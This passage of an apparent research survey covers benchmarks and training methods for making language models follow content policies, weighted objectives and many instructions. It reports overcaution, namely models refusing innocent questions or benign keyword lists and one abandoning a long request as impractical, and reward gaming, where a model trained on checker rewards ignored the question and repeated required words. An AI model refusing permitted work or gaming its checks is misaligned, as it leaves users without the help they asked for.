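Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual errors and found that at Level 0, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had made a claim or whether it was negated. GPT-5.5 could treat a statement the chatbot had only reported as one the chatbot had endorsed. At Level 1, models often applied an exception because one phrase matched it, although the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out. In one Level 2 case, GPT-5.5 listed the conditional rules themselves as broken, although it had handled the same kind of rule correctly at Level 1.

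### One rule at a time

Most guardrail models return a single verdict instead of a list of rules. To include these models, Zhang and colleagues also asked about each rule separately, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered, and combined the verdicts. The table again gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Model | Level 0 (%) | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
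| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ShieldLM-14B-Qwen | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

At Level 1, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, and GPT-5.5 from 35.3% to 51.5%. These models could apply an exception once it was placed next to the rule it modified. Their main difficulty with the full policy was apparently finding the rules that belonged together. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on single rules at Level 0, and neither it nor the guardrail models did well at Level 2, which still requires applying unfamiliar definitions. The method also needs a separate call for every rule, and someone has to organise the policy first.

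Agentic set-ups, in which a model works in steps and can check its intermediate results, gave smaller gains. On a subset of 900 cases, Zhang and colleagues ran two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, without adapting them to safety work. Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.7's exact matches from 33.3% to 41.1% at Level 1 but only from 19.4% to 20.4% at Level 2. The model's error rate at Level 2 fell further, from 36.2% to 25.8%, so it got more of the rules right but still did not often get all of them right. GPT-5.4 gained about 2 points on average with either agent. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most at Level 2 and hardly at all at Level 0.

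### Deleting the rule that was broken

SafePyramid measures how often models reach the right answer, but a model could get some rules right by recognising bad behaviour in general. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested for this by taking conversations that broke the policy and deleting the rule or rules they broke, changing nothing else. The correct verdict is then "safe", since nothing left in the policy forbids what happened. A model that relies on a fixed idea of good behaviour gets the wrong answer, as it does with the reversed labels used to test reward models.

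The conversations came from DynaBench, a benchmark whose policies contain 13.8 rules on average. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced the benchmark and a family of guardrail models, also called DynaGuard, trained on its data to enforce user-written policies. Zhang and colleagues criticise DynaBench because many of its rules, such as "Never use emojis", resemble ordinary instructions more than safety policies. Such rules are better for testing whether a model uses the policy it is given, because a general notion of safety would not forbid emojis.

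Qwen3-4B, a small general model, correctly changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it wrote out its reasoning. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised model twice as large, did so in only 36%.

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training has "eroded" the ability to reason about policies. This could have happened if DynaGuard's training data always paired a given kind of misbehaviour with a rule against it, so that the model learned to recognise the misbehaviour and stopped checking for the rule. Li and colleagues themselves suspect that DynaGuard overfitted to DynaBench. Jiang and colleagues' reward model, described with CoSAlign, behaved similarly when they deleted a rule from its safety config, probably also because of a habit learned in training.

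Other explanations are possible. The definition of the 64%, 82% and 36% leaves open whether they cover all the violating conversations or only those the model had flagged at first. This matters because Qwen3-4B seldom flags anything. The share of all conversations in which a model correctly finds a violation follows from its accuracy and F1 score:

share found = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

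On a modified version of DynaBench, where the three F1 scores match those in the deletion experiment, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 63.1% and an F1 of 26.9%, so it found violations in about 7% of all conversations. The 64% therefore rests on few cases if it covers only flagged conversations, and is raised by Qwen3-4B's habit of answering "safe" if it covers all conversations. But the reasoning version and DynaGuard-8B found violations in similar shares of conversations, about 21% and 18%, so a difference in how readily they flag text cannot explain the gap between 82% and 36%.

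Reasoning might explain part of it, since DynaGuard gave its verdicts without reasoning and Qwen3-4B improved by 18 points when it reasoned. The remaining rules may also overlap with the deleted one. If a policy bans both insults and disrespectful language, an insult still breaks the policy after the ban on insults is deleted, so "unsafe" is still correct. To isolate the effect of specialised training, the experiment would also need to test the model DynaGuard-8B was trained from.

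Li and colleagues' second test changed only the order of the rules. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%. This supports their conclusion, since the order of these rules doesn't affect the correct verdict. However, DynaGuard-8B gave the same verdict across different orders 86.7% of the time, more often than Qwen3-4B without reasoning (79.6%).

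### Which kind of training transfers

Results on PolicyGuardBench also suggest that specialised training doesn't generally make models worse at reading policies. Wen and colleagues built this benchmark from about 60,000 pairs, each containing a policy and a record of what an AI agent did on a website. A typical rule forbids clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. Neither DynaGuard nor Qwen3-4B was trained on the benchmark. In Li and colleagues' tests, DynaGuard-4B had an F1 of 77.0%, compared with 53.5% for Qwen3-4B. DynaGuard's training seems to have helped it apply new rules, whatever its effect on how the model handles deleted ones.

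Training on fixed categories of harm transferred much less well. Wen and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a standard guardrail model from Meta, had an accuracy of 42.5% and an F1 of 59.5% on PolicyGuardBench. A model that flagged every pair would get almost the same scores, because about 42% of the pairs are violations. Llama Guard 2 flagged almost nothing.

Their own model, PolicyGuard-4B, reached 90.1% accuracy after training on this kind of data, compared with 69.0% for a general Qwen3 model of the same size. To test generalisation, they trained it on four of five web domains, such as shopping and maps, and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy averaged 93.3% on the training domains and 90.8% on the new one. For every domain, GPT-4o wrote candidate rules and people refined them, so the rules for the fifth domain were new but similar in style to those used in training. People who relabelled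 287 of the pairs agreed with the benchmark 89.8% of the time, so small differences between scores near 90% mean little.

Results for LPG, Li and colleagues' own guardrail model, suggest that the variety of policies in training matters. They gave nearly every training example a newly drawn and shuffled list of rules, so that LPG could not rely on a rule's position or on a familiar list. LPG also reasons in ten internal steps that it doesn't write out. On the modified DynaBench, which shuffles many of the policies and deletes the broken rules from some, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-4B scored 59.5%. A version of LPG with the same training data but no internal reasoning scored 68.1%, so most of the lead over DynaGuard-4B probably comes from the training data. Li and colleagues do not report how often LPG changes its verdict when they delete the broken rule.

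### The same image under two policies

In Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, the text under review becomes an image.

The PolicyShiftBench benchmark contains 265 images and 28 policies, and nearly every image is allowed under one combination of policies and blocked under another. For example, a policy for family-safe settings blocks all exposed nudity, while a medical policy permits it in a medical or educational context.

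Three models first recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied each policy to these facts to produce the labels, so they do not depend on anyone's overall judgment of an image. When an image's label changes between two policies, the cause is a known difference in the rules.

Song and colleagues use a paired score to measure whether a model reads the policy. They pair two prompts that have the same image and risk category but opposite correct verdicts, and give credit only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the policy scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%. Song and colleagues did not train their own models, called PolicyShiftGuard, on the held-out policies in the table.

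| Model | Training policies: accuracy (%) | Paired score (%) | Held-out policies: accuracy (%) | Paired score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 9.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.2 | 32.1 | 58.0 | 22.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 10.8 | 51.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 42.7 | 68.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1 | 45.4 | 78.3 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6 | 79.0 | 61.1 | 50.5 |
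| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| People | 88.0 | – | 90.0 | – |

The smaller general model and the existing guardrail model GuardReasoner scored well below random guessing on the paired measure because they mostly gave an image the same verdict under both policies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored far higher.

Its training included pairs of prompts with the same image, one under a policy that blocks it and one under a policy that allows it. Alongside the usual loss, each pair adds

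L_pair = max(0, m − [s(block) − s(allow)])

Here s is the model's score for the verdict "unsafe" under each policy, and m is the amount by which the score under the blocking policy should exceed the other score. With m set to 1, scores of 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.7 under the other give a loss of 0.7, and the loss is zero once the difference reaches 1. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is always m.

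When Song and colleagues left this term out but kept the additional training prompts, the 7B model's average F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%, lower than before the additional training. Adding the paired stage raised the model's paired score on held-out policies from 57.5% to 70.4%, but lowered it on the training policies from 83.1% to 73.8%. Specialised training can therefore make a model better at reading policies when it makes the model compare opposite policies directly. *AdaGuard* (2026) uses a related approach for AI agents, with data in which changing either the rules or the agent's behaviour changes which rules are violated.

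PolicyShiftGuard-7B still did not generalise fully to the held-out policies. Its accuracy fell by 16 points from the training policies to the held-out ones, while the accuracy of GPT-5.4, Gemini and people rose, in some cases only slightly. On the held-out policies, Gemini was 8 points more accurate than PolicyShiftGuard-7B, although its paired score was lower. The held-out policies use the same seven risk categories and structured format as the training policies, so they are new rules of a familiar kind, closer to SafePyramid's first level than to its invented frameworks.

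## Objectives stated by degree: weights, target levels and side effects

Many preferences are a matter of degree, unlike a content policy that either allows a text or forbids it. Someone who asks about road charging may care a lot about brevity and only a little about balance. Developers can state such preferences in the prompt as weights or target scores. Models trained to read these numbers respond to them, within limits set by the training. Models given only words such as "slightly" and "much" often miss the requested amount and change other qualities too.

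### The weighted sum of rewards

Multi-objective training usually has a separate reward model for each objective and adds up their scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, write the combined reward as

r(x, y; w) = w₁ r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)

Here x is the query, y is the response and r_k is the score on objective k. The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose a model could give three answers about road charging:

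| Answer | Brevity | Balance | Reward with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Reward with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, one-sided | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Long, both sides | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| In between | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The short answer scores highest when the weight on brevity is above about 0.55, and the long one scores highest below that. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.9 changes nothing, so the weight does not specify how brief the answer should be. The middle answer never scores highest, although it is more balanced than the short one and briefer than the long one. A real model can write many more answers, which makes the change more gradual, but there can still be reasonable compromises that never get the highest weighted sum.

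Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF) trains a model to maximise a weighted sum of the rewards for each objective, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. MODPO adapts DPO to the same goal, using a model already trained on one objective to supply that objective's share of the reward. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that both methods need a new training run for every set of weights. If the weights vary in steps of 10 percentage points, that means 11 runs for two objectives and 66 for three.

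Shi and colleagues avoid this by training one model per objective and combining the models' token probabilities during generation, in proportion to the user's weights. The user can change the weights freely, but a new objective still requires a new model, and all the models have to run together.

### Target scores in the prompt

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, trained a single model for all mixtures of objectives by putting scores in its prompt. Reward models first score every response in an existing dataset. The method rescales each objective's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and writes them after the query, each behind a fixed marker for its objective. The model then learns to reproduce the response through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Poor responses are useful as well as good ones, because the model learns from each what to write when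 the prompt contains its scores, such as 1.4 on harmlessness and −0.6 on helpfulness.

When the model is in use, a formula turns the user's weights into target scores. With N objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 1/N gets the highest score found in the training data. The others get

target = lowest score + N × weight × (highest score − lowest score)

If scores run from −2 to 3 and the user wants 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, the target scores are 3 for harmlessness and −2 + 2 × 0.2 × 5 = 0 for helpfulness. A simple proportional conversion would set both targets lower, at 2 and −1, and it performed worse in the experiments.

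Few responses in the original data score highly on every objective, so the method has the model write 20,000 more with ambitious targets, discards those that score low on every objective, and trains on the rest. In Yang and colleagues' tests with Llama 2 7B, the method gave better trade-offs than MORLHF and took 153 GPU hours with two such rounds, compared with 1,477 for five MORLHF runs.

The method can handle new mixtures because the scores lie on a continuous scale and the training data contain many combinations of them. A model trained on nearby pairs of scores can plausibly respond to a pair that was not in its training data. This is the mildest degree of novelty described in the first section.

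Adding a new objective, such as fairness, would require a reward model for fairness, new scores for the whole dataset and another training run. The marker for humour means only "the score from this reward model", which the model learned from thousands of scored responses, and it would have no such training for a fairness marker. Adding a sentence about fairness would not give the model a learned way to use the score beside it, because training never linked the markers to descriptions. MetaAligner has no fixed slots like these markers, because it lists objectives in sentences that the underlying model could already read.

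### Weights written as text

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the weights in plain English. Their method, MAESTRO, opens the prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", then briefly describes each objective and instructs the model to favour the one with the higher weight when objectives conflict. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a response is the sum of its scores on the objectives, weighted as in the prompt.

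In one example, a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the trained model lists deer, ducks, elk and others. With 50% on each objective, it gives a shorter list and adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replies only that it can't answer the question.

MAESTRO mainly addresses the problem of which weights to train on. Lee and colleagues first tried fixed distributions. One favoured even mixtures, so that only about 4% of training prompts gave either objective less than 20% of the weight. It worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness the range of trade-offs collapsed. Another favoured lopsided mixtures, with about 59% of prompts giving one objective less than 20%. It did better on humour but still left gaps. So even when the objectives are familiar, a model can fail on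 a new mixture if its training seldom covered similar weights.

Training for the best average result can hide such a failure. Suppose 10% of weightings are difficult and already give the worst results. If a change to the model raises the reward by 0.1 on the easy weightings and lowers it by 0.1 on the difficult ones, the average still rises by 0.08, so training favours the change.

MAESTRO counters this by changing the distribution as training proceeds. One parameter α for each objective controls which weights are likely to come up. After every small batch, the method updates each parameter:

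new α = old α × exp(−η g)

Here g estimates how much the average reward would rise if α were larger, and η is the step size. With η at 0.1 and g at 0.5, α falls from 1 to about 0.95. The model then trains more often on weightings with low rewards.

On BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly risky questions, MAESTRO outperformed four rival methods when each was scored at its worst weighting. Its combined reward was 0.76 for harmlessness and helpfulness and 1.08 for humour and helpfulness. The best rival reached 0.41 and 0.67, and Rewards-in-Context was close to 0 on both. MAESTRO took about 9 GPU hours to train, compared with 102 for MORLHF at 11 weightings. On a summarisation task, however, MAESTRO's result at its worst weighting ranked fourth among the five methods.

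MAESTRO searches for weightings with low rewards, but a low reward does not necessarily mean that the model can improve much. When two objectives conflict, even the best possible answer to a 50/50 request scores lower than the best answer to a one-sided request. MAESTRO may therefore concentrate training on weightings that are hard for any model, while at other weightings the model has a larger, fixable shortfall from the best possible reward. Measuring that shortfall directly would require training a separate model for each weighting, which the method is meant to avoid.

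### Prompting without the training

Lee and colleagues also gave the weights to a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning but no training on weights, and its responses barely changed. They compared this model with MAESTRO models on pairs of objectives that the MAESTRO models had not been trained on together. A MAESTRO model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness received weights for humour and helpfulness, and one trained on humour and helpfulness received weights for harmlessness and helpfulness. The MAESTRO models covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide.

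Lee and colleagues conclude that the models learned from training to read stated preferences in general. That would make MAESTRO more flexible than Rewards-in-Context, but the test is limited. Both pairs include helpfulness, so each model was tested on only one new objective. Short, casual replies also get higher humour scores than long explanations, and the prompt describes humour as keeping it "brief and casual". A model that had learned to write less when helpfulness has a low weight could raise its humour score without understanding humour. A pair with two new objectives would be a better test. The untrained model was also a version of Llama 2 7B, from 2023, so we can infer little from its failure about how current models respond to percentages.

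Some evidence suggests that MAESTRO learned more than the quirks of particular reward models. When reward models not used in training scored the same responses, MAESTRO kept its lead on harmlessness and helpfulness, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. A rival team ran that comparison, but the result is consistent with how Rewards-in-Context ties its markers to specific scores.

### When the numbers mean little

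A percentage has an effect only if the objectives compete. Lee and colleagues checked how often two reward models ranked the same pair of responses in the same order, where 50% is chance. The harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed 26% of the time, so improving one quality usually worsens the other. Two measures of a good summary agreed 44% of the time, which left much less of a trade-off for the weights to control. With one pair of summary measures, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and even separate MORLHF models differed only slightly.

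The number also refers to a reward model's score for a quality such as harmlessness, and that score can be wrong. On another dataset, HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while one kept out of training penalised them.

Users may not know which number to ask for. Liu and colleagues give the example of balancing honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness in advice on a sensitive political topic. They train a small model to infer the weights from the query, using the scores of responses that people preferred. If a preferred response scores 2 on honesty and 1 on helpfulness, honesty gets a weight of about 73% at their formula's basic setting. But a response's high honesty score doesn't show that the person who preferred it cared most about honesty.

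### Measuring how far a text moved

Testing directly whether models follow objectives stated by degree requires qualities that a program can measure. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts and measured four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They rescaled each attribute so that 0 to 1 covered the middle 95% of scores from 8,303 news articles, stories, social media posts and programme summaries. This makes each text a point in a four-dimensional space and each request a move from one point to another.

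The prompts specify changes such as "slightly longer" or "much more formal". "Slightly" means a change of less than 0.2, and "much" means one of more than 0.5. Because these exact limits can't be determined from the wording, the scoring rounds the target and the result using the same set of bands.

If the original text is at z₀, the target at z* and the rewritten text at ẑ, the steering error is the distance from ẑ to z*. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

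miscalibration = error along the requested direction / length of the requested move

orthogonality = error at right angles to it / length of the actual move

Miscalibration measures moving too far or too little. Orthogonality is meant to capture side effects, and runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a text about road charging has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4. The user wants it harder to read, at 0.7, and just as formal. The model returns a text at 0.6 and 0.7. In the original units, the user wanted to go from about grade 6 to grade 10 in American schools, and the model reached grade 9 while making the text much more formal. Leaving out the rounding, the calculation is:

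- steering error = √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32
- miscalibration = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25
- orthogonality = 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.71

The model made three quarters of the requested change in reading difficulty, but formality changed just as much. A judge who scored only reading difficulty would miss the change in formality.

Orthogonality can also be high when only the requested attributes change. If a user asks for a text to be 0.3 harder and 0.3 less formal, and the model only makes it 0.3 harder, orthogonality is again 0.71, because the overall change differs in direction from the one requested. The main test asks for changes to three of the four attributes at once, so some of the orthogonality measured there probably comes from uneven progress on the requested attributes.

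### What better prompts and further training changed

Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but they did not move much more directly towards the target. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model, 0.718, which means its typical rewrite moved in a direction about 46 degrees away from the target. Results were similar for GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

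Chang and colleagues then tried several prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. Some added concrete advice, such as combining short sentences, or had the model plan its edits first. Others told the model not to change anything else, even if the result sounded unnatural. Adding advice and removing that instruction cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The instruction reduced side effects somewhat, but orthogonality stayed high with every prompt. It evidently also made the model more cautious about the requested change.

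Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target helped more. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower median steering error than any model with one attempt, 0.404 compared with 0.429 for GPT-4.1. The model can therefore write texts closer to the target, but it rarely does so on the first try. Beyond four attempts, each doubling of the number of attempts cut the error by at most 0.031.

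Further training was more effective. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce steering error in a simpler setting with only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality. Each request named one of them, so any change in the other was a side effect. The table gives averages on new texts.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
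| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error made the model much better at changing a text by the right amount, but orthogonality rose slightly. Orthogonality was low before training partly because the model copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, which produces no side effects. After training it never did this. The last row shows that avoiding side effects is a poor target on its own. The model trained only for that did worse on the requested change than if it had copied the text, which gives a miscalibration of 1.

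Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both attributes at once, which its training had not included. Before training, average orthogonality was 0.216 for requests to move both attributes in the same direction and 0.330 for requests to move them in opposite directions. After training, it was 0.322 and 0.317. They interpret the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes independently. However, the gap narrowed almost entirely because scores on the easier, same-direction requests got worse, though less copying may account for some of that change.

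### Whether side effects can be avoided

Some attributes are linked in ordinary language. Difficult texts are often formal, so a model that makes a text harder may also make it more formal just by writing naturally. MetaAligner's outputs became less readable when it was asked for fairness, which could have a similar cause. If such a link is unavoidable, the measure counts a property of the language as the model's error. Chang and colleagues assume that the attributes are independent and that every target is reachable when deriving their training method.

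They reply that the formulas measure different things. Reading difficulty depends on the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Nouns and adjectives make a text more formal, while pronouns, verbs and adverbs make it less formal. A writer can in principle change formality and reading difficulty separately, and the trained model did so in one example, where the request was to make a social media post more formal but easier to read. The untrained model used longer words, which alone raised the reading level by about 7 grades. The trained model also used longer words, adding about 3.5 grades, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which lowered the level by 3.9 grades.

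The models follow the usual link between the attributes. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality together, and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. To test whether the link came from the original texts, Chang and colleagues examined the changes that neither the original text nor the request explained. Attributes that rose together in the originals often moved in opposite directions in these unexplained changes. This suggests that the model adds links of its own, although the analysis was small and covered only one model.

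Some measured side effects may not matter to a reader. In another example, the trained model made a news article less formal by adding filler such as "totally getting roasted". Sentences grew from 23 to 33 words, which raised the article's score on the readability formula by nearly three grades, but few readers would find the new version harder to read. Llama 3.1 8B's judgments of which of two versions was harder to read matched the formula 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

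In the two-attribute setting, training reduced average steering error from 0.300 to 0.119, so at least 60% of the original error was avoidable. But the improvement came from changing the attributes by more accurate amounts, and orthogonality did not improve, so the result doesn't show how much of the side effects is avoidable. Skilled editors could help show this by rewriting the same texts to the same targets without changing their meaning. If they also made a text more formal whenever they made it harder to read, a user who asked for only one of those changes would have to accept some of the other.

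## IFBench and PrefEval: new constraints, many instructions and long conversations

Chang and colleagues could measure side effects because they scored the texts with formulas. Some instructions are even simpler to check. A short program can check whether an answer about road charging has more than 400 words or mentions buses three times, and better writing does not particularly help an answer pass. This avoids the halo effect and the general improvement that make many results for correction models and reward models hard to interpret.

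Such programs have tested general chat models on unfamiliar constraints and on long lists of instructions. A third test uses an LLM judge to check whether models still follow a preference after a long conversation. Most models from 2024 and 2025 did badly on all three. Newer models have improved most on long lists of simple instructions.

### Constraints that a program can check

IFEval has 25 types of constraint, such as mentioning a given word at least three times. Models with as few as 2 billion parameters now score above 80% on it. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that models have overfitted to these constraints. Developers do train on them. For example, the technical report for the large model Nemotron-4 340B describes training data built from IFEval's list.

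Pyatkin and colleagues therefore wrote 58 new constraints and attached them to 300 prompts from real users. One constraint in the resulting benchmark, IFBench, is that no two consecutive words may share a first letter. A program compares the first letters of neighbouring words, so "Cities should charge drivers" passes and "Cities can charge drivers" fails. A looser version of the score first removes opening and closing lines and some formatting, so that a phrase like "Here is my answer" doesn't cause a failure.

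TÜLU 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench after DPO training. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also scored below 50% on IFBench.

This gap measures difficulty as well as novelty, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose the new constraints to be difficult. Using only words whose lengths are prime numbers would be hard even for a person who had practised it. Another of their experiments isolates novelty better. They trained a model on constraints with one range of numbers and tested it on the same constraints with another, for example a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the tested range. A model trained on a wider range that included the tested one did as well as the model trained on the tested range, and often better.

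### What training gained and what it cost

The checking programs can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues trained TÜLU 3 on prompts with several constraints each. The constraints came from IFEval and from a set of 29 others that do not appear in IFBench. Scores in the table are percentages. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of answers.

| Version of TÜLU 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
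|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded by the checking programs | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded by the programs and a reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The second row shows generalisation, since the IFBench score rose by 19 points without training on any IFBench constraint. But answer quality fell by 12 points, because the programs check only the constraints. In an extreme case, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, with instructions to include certain words, highlight sections and write at least 972 words. The trained model ignored the question and repeated the required words in bold. GPT-4.1 also gave the original model higher scores when it judged how well answers served the request with the constraint removed.

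To limit this, Pyatkin and colleagues added an ordinary reward model. If an answer gets a positive reward V from the programs, its final reward is V + 1 when the reward model scores it above 7 and V − 0.5 otherwise. With V at 1, a good answer gets 2 and a list of repeated keywords gets 0.5. This restored most of the lost quality. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the resulting model as only slightly worse at following instructions. That is fair for IFEval, but more than three quarters of the gain on IFBench disappeared. They report this version after 1,100 training steps, so longer training might recover some of that gain.

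They also compared reinforcement learning with DPO, using the same starting model and prompts. Reinforcement learning scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 300 prompts. In this comparison, reinforcement learning was therefore clearly better only on familiar constraints.

Scores on IFBench have risen a great deal since then. In May 2026, Ai2, which released the benchmark, published results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation. Grok 4.20 scored 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%. Three recent Claude models scored only 54% to 59%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability. According to Ai2, gains in areas such as coding rarely improve instruction following.

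Grok 4.3 has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, at 83.3%. The page may not cover the newest models, since the version of the overall index described in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* leaves out IFBench. The constraints have also been public since 2025, so some developers may have trained on them or on close copies, as they did with IFEval. A high score is therefore no longer sure evidence that a model can follow constraints it didn't see in training.

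### From ten instructions to five thousand

A developer's system prompt may contain dozens of rules, each easy to follow alone. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models follow many simple instructions together, using a benchmark called IFScale. Each model had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words, and a program counted how many appeared exactly as specified. The table shows the percentage of words included, averaged over five runs, for some of the models.

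| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 77.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100.0 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

The best reasoning models were almost perfect up to at least 150 words, and then their accuracy fell quickly. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell steadily, while the weakest models lost most of theirs by 100 words. A test with ten instructions would not have shown a difference between Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

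With about 150 to 200 instructions, models tended to drop those near the end of the list. GPT-4.1 mini already did this at 100 instructions, where it was 3.4 times as likely to miss a required word from the last third of the list as one from the first. Beyond 300, failures spread more evenly over the list, so moving important rules to the top helps less. As the list grew, models left words out altogether more often than they used a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

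Most reports stayed coherent, but those by o3 and o4-mini deteriorated. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword. Here too, models followed the constraints but did the task less well. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a more serious case from another study, where a requirement about the answer's form cut one model's accuracy on school mathematics from 93% to 27%.

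The number of instructions a model can handle also depends on how often it has to apply them. Kutomanov asked GPT-4o mini to follow rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only about 18 when the words to replace appeared most densely in the text.

Newer models have largely overcome the limits that IFScale found. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, reran the benchmark in 2026. Its report, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, says that new models included all 500 words, so the company enlarged the list. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% accuracy on lists of up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words when the list reached about 750, and it omitted nearly half of the words on a list of 2,000.

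Some models failed in other ways. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some requests, apparently because the long random lists contained combinations of words that triggered its safety filter. With very long lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its whole output on reasoning and wrote little or no report, while GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical.

Arize, a vendor, ran this test without peer review, but it first repeated the original experiment on three older models and got similar results. The main limitation is that a model can satisfy each keyword instruction without considering the others, whereas the rules of a content policy often modify one another, as they do in SafePyramid.

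### Why high reliability per instruction is not enough

An average of 95% sounds high, but a developer may need every rule to hold in the same answer. If a model follows each of n instructions with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that it follows all of them is

P(all) = pⁿ

When p is 0.98, the chance of following every instruction is 82% for 10 instructions, 67% for 20 and 13% for 100. To follow all 20 instructions 90% of the time, the model would need to follow each one 99.5% of the time.

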